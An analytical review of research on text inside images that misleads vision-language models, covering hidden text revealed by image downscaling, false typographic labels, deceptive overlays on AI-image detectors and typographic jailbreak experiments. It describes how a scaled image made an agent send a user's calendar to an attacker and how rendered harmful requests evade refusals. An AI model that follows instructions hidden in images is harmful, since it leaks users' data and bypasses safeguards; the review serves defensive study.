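Turning "SORRY ROBOT" into "HAPPY HUMAN" takes 9 edits out of 11 characters, so these unrelated phrases still have a similarity of 0.18. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest average similarity for shaded text at 512 pixels, 0.32. Comparing each answer with the shaded text from a different image would show how much of that score arises by chance.

The guided prompt raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on the outlines from 80.3% to 99.7%. With the plain prompt, Luna returned an average of 1.70 texts per image, so some of its errors may have come from reporting both layers at once.

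### What DecoyBench leaves open

With 300 images per model, sampling error is small. For a model that read none of the shaded texts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 1.3%. The result is much less certain for other kinds of overlaid text, because every image uses the same font style. İncidelen and colleagues did not vary the contrast or density of the shading, and they tested no sizes between 64 and 512 pixels, so the point at which models switch from one text to the other is unknown. They suggest the problem might matter for watermarks, stamps and archival documents, but tested none of these.

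The human results come from only ten readers, too few to represent people with different eyesight or screens. Each reader saw images at both sizes, but the paper does not report the order. Anyone who saw the small version of an image first would have known the text in the shading before seeing the large one. Readers also knew from the instructions that an image might contain more than one text. The 96.0% figure therefore describes what people can read when they look carefully, and a user glancing at a web page might notice much less.

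All the texts were in English. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) tested distorted Chinese characters and overlapping English words, and also found that people could read writing that VLMs could not. It attributes the failure to the models lacking human-like expectations about how characters divide into parts. The failures on DecoyBench seem to need a different explanation, since the models could read the shaded letters once the image was smaller.

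### When the user and the model see different text

Many applications shrink large images before a model receives them. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how attackers can exploit this step for prompt injection. The security company made images that looked harmless at full size but revealed instructions when shrunk. This differs from DecoyBench, where people can read both texts in the large image.

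The attack worked on several Google products, including the Gemini web interface, the Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant on an Android phone, as well as on Genspark, an AI agent service. In the command-line demonstration, a user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture, and the model then sent the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool didn't show the user the smaller image that the model received, and Vertex AI Studio showed only the full-size original. The command-line attack also depended on a setting that approved actions in connected services without asking the user.

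These were demonstrations, and Trail of Bits reports no success rates. The post includes no response from Google or Genspark. Its list of affected products dates from August 2025, so it does not show which are still vulnerable.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect on 300 images with hidden instructions. They tested GPT-4o, from 2024, and three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash). An attack succeeded if a model did not report the hidden text at 512 pixels but reported it after the image was shrunk. The average attack success rate was 58.75% at 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336.

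The effect was therefore strong only when the final image was tiny, far below the usual size limits of current commercial models. It is less clear whether the final size or the amount of shrinking matters more. Going from 512 to 64 pixels reduces the width by a factor of eight. OpenAI's "low" detail setting shrinks an image 4,096 pixels wide by the same factor, but the result is still 512 pixels wide. The test did not include larger originals. It compared a model's readings at two sizes, without human readers, so it cannot show whether a person would have noticed the text.

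A model can also read an instruction without following it. Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages used by AI agents. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 67.67% of cases, compared with 37.33% for a baseline set of images, and took a relevant harmful action in 4.00%, compared with 2.33%. For GPT-4o, harmful actions rose from 1.67% to 3.67%. If each rate is based on 300 cases, the two models took five and six more harmful actions than at baseline, which is within the margin of error.

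### Showing users what the model receives

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If an application must transform an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the version the model will receive, including in command-line tools. DecoyBench offers some indirect support for such previews, because people read the shaded text in 98.7% of the 64-pixel images, about as often as the models did. A preview at that size would have shown them what the model was going to read. But those readers had been asked to look for text, and a busy user might approve a preview without examining it.

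An accurate preview must show the image as the provider will resize it. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* documentation describes a setting that makes the Claude API reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it. The error message gives the largest size that fits, so the application can shrink the image itself, show the result to the user and send that copy to the model.

Anthropic presents this setting as a way to keep click positions accurate, not as a security feature, and automatic resizing remains the default. The setting does not cover PDF pages, which Anthropic's servers turn into images at sizes the developer cannot control.

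A preview doesn't help when an agent collects images with nobody watching. Trail of Bits considers limits on what a model can do to be the strongest defence. In particular, text inside an image should not be able to trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. Requiring confirmation would have interrupted the calendar attack even if the user had never seen the hidden instruction.

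Software can also look for the mismatch. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that compares the text a model reads in the full-size image with the text it reads in nine smaller versions, and rejects the image if new text appears consistently. On 70 attack images, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the attacker adapted to the detector, it still reduced the ASR from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 new images. Ordinary compression and blurring had almost no effect.

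The detector rejected none of 70 harmless images, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%. It also has to read every image ten times. Harmless images with two layers of text could be especially difficult for it, since the DecoyBench images show the same mismatch that the detector treats as a sign of an attack.

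## False labels written on pictures

Text in an image doesn't have to be hidden to mislead a model. Typographic attacks work with a false label in plain view.

### From CLIP to early VLMs

Researchers first noticed the problem in CLIP, when Alec Radford, who developed the model, saw that it was learning to read. Goh, Olah and colleagues studied the consequences in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). When CLIP chooses between candidate labels, a word written in the picture can move the picture's vector towards the label with the same meaning and so outweigh the object. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a unit inside CLIP that responded both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. By activating this unit, the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten words often led to wrong labels too.

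A true label raises accuracy instead of lowering it. *Pixels still beat text* describes a test with handwritten category names pasted onto images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. CLIP's accuracy was 87.37% without the names and 100% when every name was correct.

In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to complete VLMs. They printed a wrong answer on each picture and asked a multiple-choice question. On 500 pictures of objects, LLaVA-v1.5 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023, scored 97.8% without the added word. The table shows their accuracy with the word added. The first two rows run from the least to the most visible setting, and the last two give the lowest and highest scores.

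| Feature varied | LLaVA-v1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Font size, 3 to 15 pixels | 81.2% → 40.0% | 97.6% → 62.2% |
| Opacity, 20% to 100% | 97.6% → 39.6% | 94.8% → 61.6% |
| Colour, 23 options | 37.8% to 58.8% | 64.4% to 86.0% |
| Position, 16 options | 39.2% to 63.4% | 62.8% to 70.6% |

Larger and more opaque words lowered accuracy more. Every colour and position also lowered accuracy, but by very different amounts. White and yellow words were among the most harmful and dark orange and dark yellow among the least, possibly because light text stood out better against the photographs. Cheng and colleagues did not ask the models to transcribe the words, so the words may have been illegible in some of the harmless settings.

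False words written on pictures lowered LLaVA-v1.5's accuracy by an average of 42.3 points across questions about objects, colours, counts and general knowledge, but more descriptive prompts reduced the loss. Telling the model to focus on visual features cut it to 31.6 points. Telling the model to describe the picture in detail, then look again for anything it had missed, cut the loss to 18.2 points, and adding an instruction to ignore the writing cut it further to 13.9. Adding the same instruction to the prompt about visual features lowered the loss only from 31.6 to 30.1 points.

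CLIP also improved when its candidate labels mentioned the writing, for example by naming both the object pictured and the word written on it. Accuracy on pictures with writing on them rose by 30 points in one version of CLIP and 58 in another. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder retains information about both the object and the word, but that short labels can't express the difference. In practice, though, whoever writes the candidate labels wouldn't know in advance which word to mention.

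### Handwritten notes in photographs

Printing words onto existing pictures is convenient, but an attacker in the physical world would need a sign or sticker. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses photographs of 1,162 scenes, each with a handwritten sticky note next to an object. Nine people took the photographs on different phones, using 660 kinds of object and 206 words. Each scene also has a clean version, with the note's writing painted over, and a synthetic version, with the same word added digitally in a standard font.

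The models chose between the object's name and the false word, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Across 99 CLIP-style models, accuracy averaged about 26 points lower with handwritten words than on the clean scenes, and 36 points lower with synthetic words. The table shows one of these models and six of the 12 complete VLMs, which date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Clean | Handwritten | Synthetic |
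|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

The CLIP model in the first row follows the handwritten word about two-thirds of the time. Both LLaVA models use it as their vision encoder, yet handwriting lowers the larger model's score by only 14 points, compared with 39 for the smaller one. A stronger language model can apparently make up for much of the encoder's weakness.

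Replacing the encoder with a more robust one did not help. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a small LLaVA model with a different CLIP encoder, which on its own lost 25 points to handwriting, while the original encoder lost 65. The new VLM scored 45.5% on the handwritten notes, lower than the original's 54.7%. The new model's accuracy on clean images was also lower, at 89.7% compared with 97.2%, so the new combination may have been poorly tuned. A short warning not to be fooled by typographic attacks also made no clear difference, which fits the weak effect of such instructions in LLaVA-v1.5.

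Real and synthetic labels usually have the same effect on a given scene. In the 12 complete VLMs, both attacks succeeded or both failed on about 81% of scenes. Some agreement is inevitable, because a model that resists nearly every attack will resist both kinds. Based on the accuracy figures, the two outcomes would agree about 66% of the time even if they were unrelated within each model, so the link is real but far from perfect.

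Synthetic words were clearly more harmful than handwriting for CLIP-style models, but slightly less harmful on average for complete VLMs. Westerhoff and colleagues consider synthetic attacks a reliable substitute for real ones. That seems reasonable for comparing models, but the loss measured with synthetic words can differ from the loss with real ones, by about 13 points for Gemma 3 12B. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests household robots, cites the similarity between synthetic and real attacks as a reason for using physical stickers.

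These notes have almost no effect on some newer models. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, found that GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, scored 99.1% with the handwritten notes and 99.0% with the synthetic words. It scored 54.8% on another set, in which a VLM wrote misleading text to suit each picture. Removing the influence of that text raised the score to 76.7%, so the text caused many of the errors. An unrelated word on a sticky note may now be too easy a test.

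### Restyling a word or changing it

Lu and colleagues also tested the effects of a label's appearance and meaning separately. In 600 attacked pictures, they changed only the area containing the added text. Five edits kept the words but changed how they looked, using blur, lower contrast, a new font, slight rotation or smaller letters. Five others changed or removed the meaning, for example by substituting a vague word such as "object", scrambling the letters or deleting the text.

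Writing false labels on pictures lowered accuracy from 88.92% to 57.08%, averaged over Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B. Restyling the words raised accuracy to 64.64%, recovering 24% of the loss. Changing or removing the words' meaning raised it to 86.57%, recovering 93%.

The restyling was mild so that the words would stay readable. The letters shrank by half and turned by six degrees. Stronger blur or smaller type would presumably have protected the models better by making the label illegible. The comparison shows that a readable false label stays harmful in many styles, but size and contrast could still matter near the limit of legibility.

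### Real photographs and AI-generated pictures

Recognising an object is fairly easy, and the picture usually contains enough evidence to contradict a false label. It is harder to tell whether a picture is a photograph or AI-generated. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) tests how false labels affect this judgment.

The experiments used seven VLMs: three specialised detectors (Ivy-xDetector, Veritas++ and BusterX++), two general open-weight models (Qwen3.8-24B and GLM-4.6V-Flash), and two commercial models from 2026 (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5). The pictures came from Ivy-Fake (1,250 real and 1,250 generated images) and a subset of GenImage (909 real and 1,000 generated).

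Each picture received one of five overlays. Four pointed to the wrong answer: the name of the false class, an instruction to give the false answer, a file path implying a false origin, and a company logo. The fifth, a control, was two random words. Lee and colleagues calculated the attack success rate (ASR) only over pictures that the model had classified correctly without an overlay. The table gives the ASR for the two commercial models on Ivy-Fake.

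| Overlay | GPT-5.4, real called fake | GPT-5.4, fake called real | Sonnet 5, real called fake | Sonnet 5, fake called real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 6.7% | 3.9% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| Class name | 32.9% | 45.2% | 61.0% | 37.2% |
| Instruction | 32.5% | 57.8% | 35.4% | 40.2% |
| File path | 79.5% | 17.4% | 97.4% | 13.8% |
| Logo | 41.4% | 46.0% | 30.8% | 31.8% |

Covering part of a picture with random words, as a control, causes some errors, but far fewer than a meaningful overlay does. The random words match the instruction in length, but file paths are longer and cover more of the picture, so some of their effect may come from the extra coverage.

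### Two directions of error

A false label could discredit real evidence by calling a photograph generated, or help a forgery pass by calling a generated picture real. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly every false file path that implied AI generation but only about one in seven that implied a real photograph. Lee and colleagues show an example in which a model treats a path implying AI generation as evidence but dismisses one implying a real photograph as misleading.

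That difference may be partly sensible, because a forger has a reason to mark a picture as real, whereas few people would mark their own photograph as fake. But the models did not apply this caution consistently. Plain instructions fooled GPT-5.4 more often when they presented a fake as real than when they presented a real photograph as fake.

The two rates also start from different accuracies. Without any overlay, GPT-5.4 recognised 97.2% of the real pictures in Ivy-Fake but only 48.7% of the generated ones. The 57.8% ASR for instructions therefore applies only to the 609 fakes it had recognised. If it then missed 352 of those, it would still detect 257, or about 21% of all 1,250 fakes.

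### Why reasoning modes did worse

Three of the models, BusterX++, Qwen3.8 and GLM-4.6V-Flash, can either answer directly or reason first. Reasoning had the higher attack success rate (ASR) in 42 of 48 comparisons, which covered each model with four misleading overlays, two directions and two collections. When a false class name appeared on real pictures from Ivy-Fake, Qwen3.8's ASR rose from 42.4% in direct mode to 87.1% in reasoning mode.

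The count makes the pattern look more uniform than it is, because six of the 42 increases, all in GLM-4.6V-Flash, were smaller than one point. ASR also covers different pictures in each mode, because it includes only those that the model had classified correctly in that mode. Qwen3.8 recognised 93.0% of the real Ivy-Fake pictures in direct mode and 77.4% in reasoning mode, so reasoning made it more likely to call a picture fake even without an overlay. This could explain some of the increase on real pictures, but not the increases on generated ones.

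The published examples suggest that a model that reasons before answering may count the overlay as evidence, though Lee and colleagues do not claim to explain the effect. It seems to conflict with the results for LLaVA-v1.5, where describing the picture first made false labels less harmful. The tasks may account for the difference. A detailed description of a dog helps the model reach the right answer, whereas a description of a convincing fake may contain nothing as definite as the words printed on it.

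Larger language models were generally misled less by the sticky notes, but among three sizes of Qwen3.5, the two larger ones were often easier to mislead about a picture's origin. With a false class name on real pictures, the ASR was 56.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, 90.4% for the 9-billion one and 88.8% for the 27-billion one. Each figure is based on at most 90 pictures.

### Size, opacity and position

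Lee and colleagues tested the overlay's appearance on 200 pictures that both Ivy-xDetector and Veritas++ had classified correctly. They did not include the commercial models in this test. Each pooled figure below covers 1,600 attempts, combining the two detectors, four misleading overlays and both directions of error. Font size is given as a percentage of the picture's shorter side.

| Font size | ASR | Opacity | ASR |
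|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22.69% | 5% | 12.50% |
| 4% | 32.38% | 20% | 24.44% |
| 6% | 34.31% | 40% | 30.44% |
| 10% | 36.63% | 95% | 34.31% |

The effect levels off as font size and opacity increase. Raising the font size from 2% to 4% accounts for about 70% of the total increase with font size, and raising opacity from 5% to 40% accounts for more than 80% of the increase with opacity. One would expect this if the overlay mainly has to be legible, although nobody asked the detectors to transcribe it. Capitals in a 2% font are about 7 pixels tall on a picture whose shorter side is 512 pixels. The largest font often failed to render properly, so its true effect could be somewhat greater.

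Position mattered less, with the pooled ASR ranging only from 34.31% to 37.94% across six positions. These figures combine two detectors with opposite patterns. One was most vulnerable to text at the bottom centre (41.25%, compared with 32.50% at the top centre), while the other was generally more vulnerable to text at the top. Position mattered much more for LLaVA-v1.5, whose accuracy varied by 24 points, so the small pooled range does not generalize to other models.

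The 99 CLIP-style models were also less accurate on the sticky-note photographs when the note filled more of the picture. But the photographs differed in other ways too. A larger note might accompany a smaller or more distant object, which would be harder to recognise anyway. The overlay test is stronger evidence that larger text reduces accuracy, because it changes the size of the text on the same pictures.

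### Disabling the heads that carry text

The same distinction between correlation and cause applies inside a model. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP that pass written words into its final answer. CLIP's vision transformer collects information from image patches in an extra vector, the summary token, which ends up representing the whole image. Attention heads, small units within each layer, determine which patches the summary token draws on.

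Hufe and colleagues first trained linear probes to identify the false word from the summary token. The probes were more than 99% accurate at the final layer of every CLIP version tested, and their accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network. This shows that the token contains information about the word, but not that CLIP uses that information to choose a label.

One linear probe perfectly separated pictures with added words from the originals, but it missed real writing in many of the original photographs because it had learned superficial traces of how the researchers added the text.

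To test the cause, the researchers ranked the heads by how much attention each gave to patches containing text. They then went through the heads one at a time, switching off only each head's contribution to the summary token. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on falsely labelled pictures, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point. In the smallest model, this disabled eight of the 144 heads.

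If turning off a head changes the answer for the same picture, the head must have influenced the answer. Hufe and colleagues also gradually raised and lowered the heads' attention to the patches, and the false label became more likely as attention rose and less likely as it fell. Because adjusting the heads alone changed the result, a separate factor affecting both the heads and the errors can't fully explain the link between them.

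The gains were largest for a version called ViT-G. The table shows its results on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, with and without false words. The third row shows a simpler defence, in which OCR software finds and blurs writing before CLIP processes the picture.

| ViT-G | Ordinary pictures | Falsely labelled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.24% | 46.70% |
| Text heads off | 82.58% | 68.76% |
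| Text blurred | 83.20% | 79.56% |

Disabling the heads raised accuracy on falsely labelled pictures by 22.06 points and lowered it by 0.66 points on ordinary ones. It also helped with handwritten notes, which were not used to choose the heads. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 handwritten attacks, the five versions of CLIP gained between 11.9 and 16.6 points. The remaining losses in accuracy suggest that some written information still affects the models through other routes.

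The main drawback of disabling the heads is that the models read less accurately. On a standard test of word recognition, accuracy fell by roughly 8 to 30 points, depending on the model and the number of candidate words. The smallest model dropped from 55.5% to 25.0% in the easier version of the test. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend the altered models only where the danger from false text outweighs the value of reading. Blurring worked better in all five versions of CLIP, but software must search every new picture for text, while the heads only have to be disabled once.

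Disabling the text heads might be useful in diagnosing skin lesions. False labels reduced a medical CLIP model's accuracy on one set of melanoma pictures from 84.1% to 62.1%, and disabling the heads raised it to 81.4%. The method may help a complete VLM such as LLaVA much less, because its language model also receives the individual patch vectors, which still contain the writing. Hufe and colleagues did not test this.

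### When the writing is the evidence

A model that ignored all writing would fail at many ordinary tasks. If two identical jars of white crystals carry the labels "salt" and "sugar", the labels are the best evidence of what is inside. The text on a stop sign is an instruction to drivers, and an "R" on an X-ray can mark the right side of the body. In the sticky-note test, following the word counts as an error because the question is about the object and the note is unrelated to it.

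Models already take some account of whether words in a picture are relevant to the question. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced the false labels on 1,810 pictures with other words. When the new words were irrelevant to the question, accuracy was close to its level on clean pictures, whether or not the words matched something in the scene. When the words were relevant, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher if the picture supported them than if it didn't. Relevant words therefore have the most influence, which can help the models but is dangerous when the words are false.

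Lu and colleagues propose a defence meant to preserve that usefulness. The model picks out any writing that could affect its answer. Software then makes two copies of the picture, replacing that writing with different irrelevant words in each. If the model gives the same answer to both copies, the system accepts that answer, because it evidently does not depend on the writing. Otherwise, the system keeps the answer to the original picture.

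With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this procedure corrected 73.9% of the errors caused by false labels and retained 80.5% of the model's usual score on questions that require reading. Using the answer from a single edited copy corrected slightly more errors (76.5%) but retained only 40.5% of the reading score. The fallback lets the model use accurate signs and packaging, but it also lets a false label influence the answer whenever the two edited copies produce different answers.

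The procedure also cannot establish who wrote a label. A generator's logo may correctly indicate a picture's origin, or someone may have added it later to discredit a photograph. Lee and colleagues found that overlaying the correct class name fixed many of the detectors' mistakes. On 100 pictures that Veritas++ had misclassified, the correct name fixed 61%, compared with 15% for random words. The detector improved only because the added label was true.

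## Font size, rotation and blur in jailbreak tests

A typographic jailbreak, unlike a false label, also has to get past a model's training to refuse. To test how the text's appearance affects this, Balakrishnan and colleagues at Cisco varied the font size, angle, sharpness and contrast of harmful requests.

The 1,000 prompts came from a version of the public safety test SALAD-Bench whose prompts include known jailbreak techniques. About 40% fall under toxic content and biased representation, 25% under malicious use and 14% under misinformation. Each model received every prompt both as typed text and as an image. The image showed the prompt in black sans-serif type on a white square and came with a neutral typed instruction. The selection left out prompts too long to fit on the square in the largest font, so the results may not hold for long prompts.

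The four models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-VL-4B, all from 2025. Balakrishnan and colleagues accessed the three commercial models through Microsoft Azure with its guardrails turned off, and ran Qwen3-VL themselves. The attack success rates (ASRs) therefore reflect each model's own refusals, without the filters a commercial product might add.

### Font size

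The font-size experiment used twelve sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. The averages below are calculated from the published results for the ten sizes from 10 pixels up.

| Format | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 6 px | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Image, 8 px | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Image, 10 px | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Image, 12 px | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
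| Image, 20 px | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Image, 28 px | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Average, 10 to 28 px | 6.5% | 18.2% | 74.1% | 44.8% |
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

Success was lowest at 6 pixels for every model, rose steeply, and levelled off at about 10 to 12 pixels. Between 6 and 8 pixels, Mistral's success rate rose about 90% of the way to its plateau average, while the rates for Claude and GPT-4o rose only a little over half the way.

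Qwen3-VL still had an ASR of 23.9% at 6 pixels, more than half its later average. It may have read some of the text. The judge's broad criteria could also have contributed to the score, since a model that read only a few words might guess the rest and still produce something useful.

Making type larger seems to have little effect once it is legible. Claude is a possible exception, since attacks succeeded 21.6% of the time at 10 pixels and an average of 17.8% at the nine larger sizes. But singling out the highest of ten results exaggerates the difference, so the 10-pixel test would have to be repeated to show whether attacks on Claude succeed more often with small, legible type.

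### Variation between repeated runs

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested plain 20-pixel type twice, once in the font-size experiment and once as the baseline for their other visual changes. Comparing the two runs gives an idea of how much the attack success rate varies when the rendering is nominally the same.

| 20-pixel type | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
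| Font-size experiment | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Baseline for other changes | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Difference, in points | −1.7 | +1.6 | +0.7 | −4.8 |

For two independent samples of n prompts, with success rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate 95% margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For Qwen3-VL this gives 4.4 points, slightly less than the 4.8-point gap. Two runs on the same prompts should normally agree better than two independent samples, because neither run gets an easier set. The gap may therefore have a cause other than chance, such as a changed software setting. The images' embedding distance, described below, also differs slightly between the runs (1.115 and 1.110), which suggests that the images or prompts were not quite identical.

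The paper describes mid-range fonts as the most effective, and both GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL had their highest attack success rate (ASR) at 20 pixels. In the second run, each model's ASR at 20 pixels was within the range of its results for other readable sizes. The data support a roughly constant ASR across readable sizes, with no reliable peak.

### Background, contrast, blur and rotation

The other experiment applied nine visual changes to the 20-pixel images.

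| Change | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Grey background | 8.1% | 17.0% | 76.0% | 44.0% |
| Low contrast | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Inverted colours | 5.4% | 17.4% | 74.0% | 43.5% |
| Random noise | 5.1% | 16.6% | 74.4% | 41.8% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Rotation by 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
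| Rotation by 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Inverting the colours changed no model's ASR by more than 0.6 points. Grey backgrounds, lower contrast and noise had slightly larger effects, up to 3.1 points, but none is clearly distinguishable from chance. Ide and colleagues suggested redrawing text in black on white as one safeguard against misleading colours, but these results suggest it would probably do little against these jailbreaks. If the redrawing software could still read a blurred request, the clearer version might even help the attacker.

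The paper reports that a grey background slightly raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o, from 6.0% to 8.1%. That gain of 2.1 points is within the margin of error of about 2.2 points, so it could easily be chance. Against the other run of plain type, which scored 7.7%, the gain would be only 0.4 points. Qwen3-VL's gain of 0.6 points is far smaller than the gap between its two plain runs. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest grey may have increased the text's contrast, but black type contrasts less with grey than with white.

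Heavy blur cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 96% for Claude, 64% for Mistral, 55% for GPT-4o and 42% for Qwen3-VL. It reduced ASR more than any other change for every model except Qwen3-VL, for which a 90° rotation had a larger effect. This blur spreads each point of ink with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, while the strokes of a 20-pixel font are about 2 pixels wide, so neighbouring strokes run together. Combining blur with noise and low contrast reduced ASR less than heavy blur alone. The combination probably used a milder blur, although the paper doesn't specify its strength.

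The measured effect of moderate blur on Qwen3-VL depends on the baseline. A Cisco blog post by Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues reports a 10-point drop, which matches a comparison with the 48.2% baseline from the font-size experiment. The drop is 5.1 points when measured from the 43.4% baseline in the experiment that included the blurred images. That is about the same size as the unexplained 4.8-point gap between the two baselines.

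Rotation had a much clearer effect. A 30° rotation cut Claude's ASR from 18.0% to 8.3%, a 54% drop that was slightly larger than Mistral's 49%. The paper's text groups Claude with GPT-4o as less affected, but Claude lost fewer percentage points than Mistral (9.7 compared with 36.8) only because it started from a much lower rate. The blog post correctly reports that a 30° rotation roughly halved attack success for Claude, Mistral and Qwen3-VL.

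GPT-4o's attack success rate was practically unchanged at 30° of rotation. Its baseline was only 6.0%, so it could not fall much, but 1,000 prompts are enough to rule out a halving like the one in the other three models.

A square page rotated by 30° no longer fits its frame, so software has to shrink the text or crop the corners. Either change could make the attack less successful even if the angle had no effect. Rotating the page by 90° reduced success about as much, even though the page still fits its frame, so shrinking and cropping cannot be the main reason rotation matters.

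### Typed requests and images

Typed requests succeeded far more often than images against GPT-4o (35.6% versus 7.7%) and Claude (46.6% versus 21.6%), but only slightly more often against Qwen3-VL (48.9% versus 48.2%). The image figures are each model's highest of twelve results, so they make images look more effective than they typically were. Using Qwen3-VL's average for readable sizes instead widens its gap from 0.7 points to about 4.

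Balakrishnan and colleagues also describe Mistral's rates for text and images as comparable, although typed requests succeeded 9.5 points more often than requests in the most successful image format. The margin of error for that difference is about 3.5 points, so Mistral very probably refused more often when the request was an image. The comparison of 16 models by Wang and colleagues, discussed later, shows how far such differences extend to other models.

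The gap between text and image success rates depends heavily on how the prompts were made. SALAD-Bench includes prompts produced by GCG, an automated search that adds a string of characters chosen to weaken refusals. These prompts succeeded against GPT-4o 76.4% of the time as text and 4.9% as images. They make up 23% of the prompts but account for about 58% of GPT-4o's overall gap, as calculated from the published rates.

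This may be because GCG optimises its strings as text tokens. When the same characters are rendered as an image, the model receives visual tokens instead of the exact sequence that GCG optimised. Qwen3-VL fits this explanation less well, since GCG prompts succeeded about equally often in both forms (71.6% and 72.9%). The model may comply with many of the underlying requests whether or not the string has any effect. Testing the same requests without the strings would show how much the strings contribute.

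More conventional jailbreak prompts, which make up 58% of the set, showed a smaller gap in GPT-4o, succeeding 10.1% of the time as text and 2.2% as images. In Claude, their success rate fell from 42.8% as text to 21.0% as images.

These results do not show that images are safer than typed text in a commercial product. Attackers use images partly because they may get past filters that check only typed text, and the experiment ran with those filters off. On a service that blocks most typed attacks but never inspects images, image attacks could succeed more often than typed ones.

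### Embedding distance

Balakrishnan and colleagues also tried to predict whether an attack would succeed without running it on the target model. They used JinaCLIP, which works like CLIP, and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which belongs to the same family as one of the tested VLMs. Both are embedding models, which turn text and images into vectors in a shared space.

For each prompt, they measured the distance between the vector i of its image and the vector t of its text, after scaling both to length 1:

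d = | i/|i| − t/|t| |

As with the distances measured in CLIP, d lies between 0 and 2, and it can be converted to cosine similarity using d² = 2 − 2 × similarity. With JinaCLIP, larger writing brought the image vector closer to the vector of the typed prompt. The average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, which corresponds to a rise in similarity from about 0.20 to 0.41.

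They then compared distance with success using Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. If d is the average distance at one font size, s is the ASR at that size, and a bar marks the average over all sizes, then

r = Σ(d − d̄)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Across the twelve sizes, the correlation r between distance and ASR was between −0.71 and −0.93 for every combination of embedding model and target, so the ASR tended to be higher when the distance was smaller. An r of −1 would mean that the ASR falls in an exact straight line as distance grows, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

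This relationship depends almost entirely on the two smallest font sizes, 6 and 8 pixels. The table compares the published correlations with ones calculated from the published averages without those two sizes.

| Target | JinaCLIP, all sizes | JinaCLIP, 10 to 28 px | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, all sizes | Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 10 to 28 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.80 | +0.21 | −0.84 | +0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.73 | +0.80 | −0.81 | +0.46 |
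| Mistral Large 3 | −0.71 | −0.13 | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.80 | −0.57 | −0.93 | −0.59 |

With ten sizes, a correlation must be at least about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only Claude's correlation with JinaCLIP distance reaches that, and it has the opposite sign, with success rising as distance grows. It depends largely on the unusually high ASR at 10 pixels and falls to +0.40 without it. Distance is therefore a poor predictor of which readable font sizes will succeed, though there was little variation to predict because the ASR had already levelled off.

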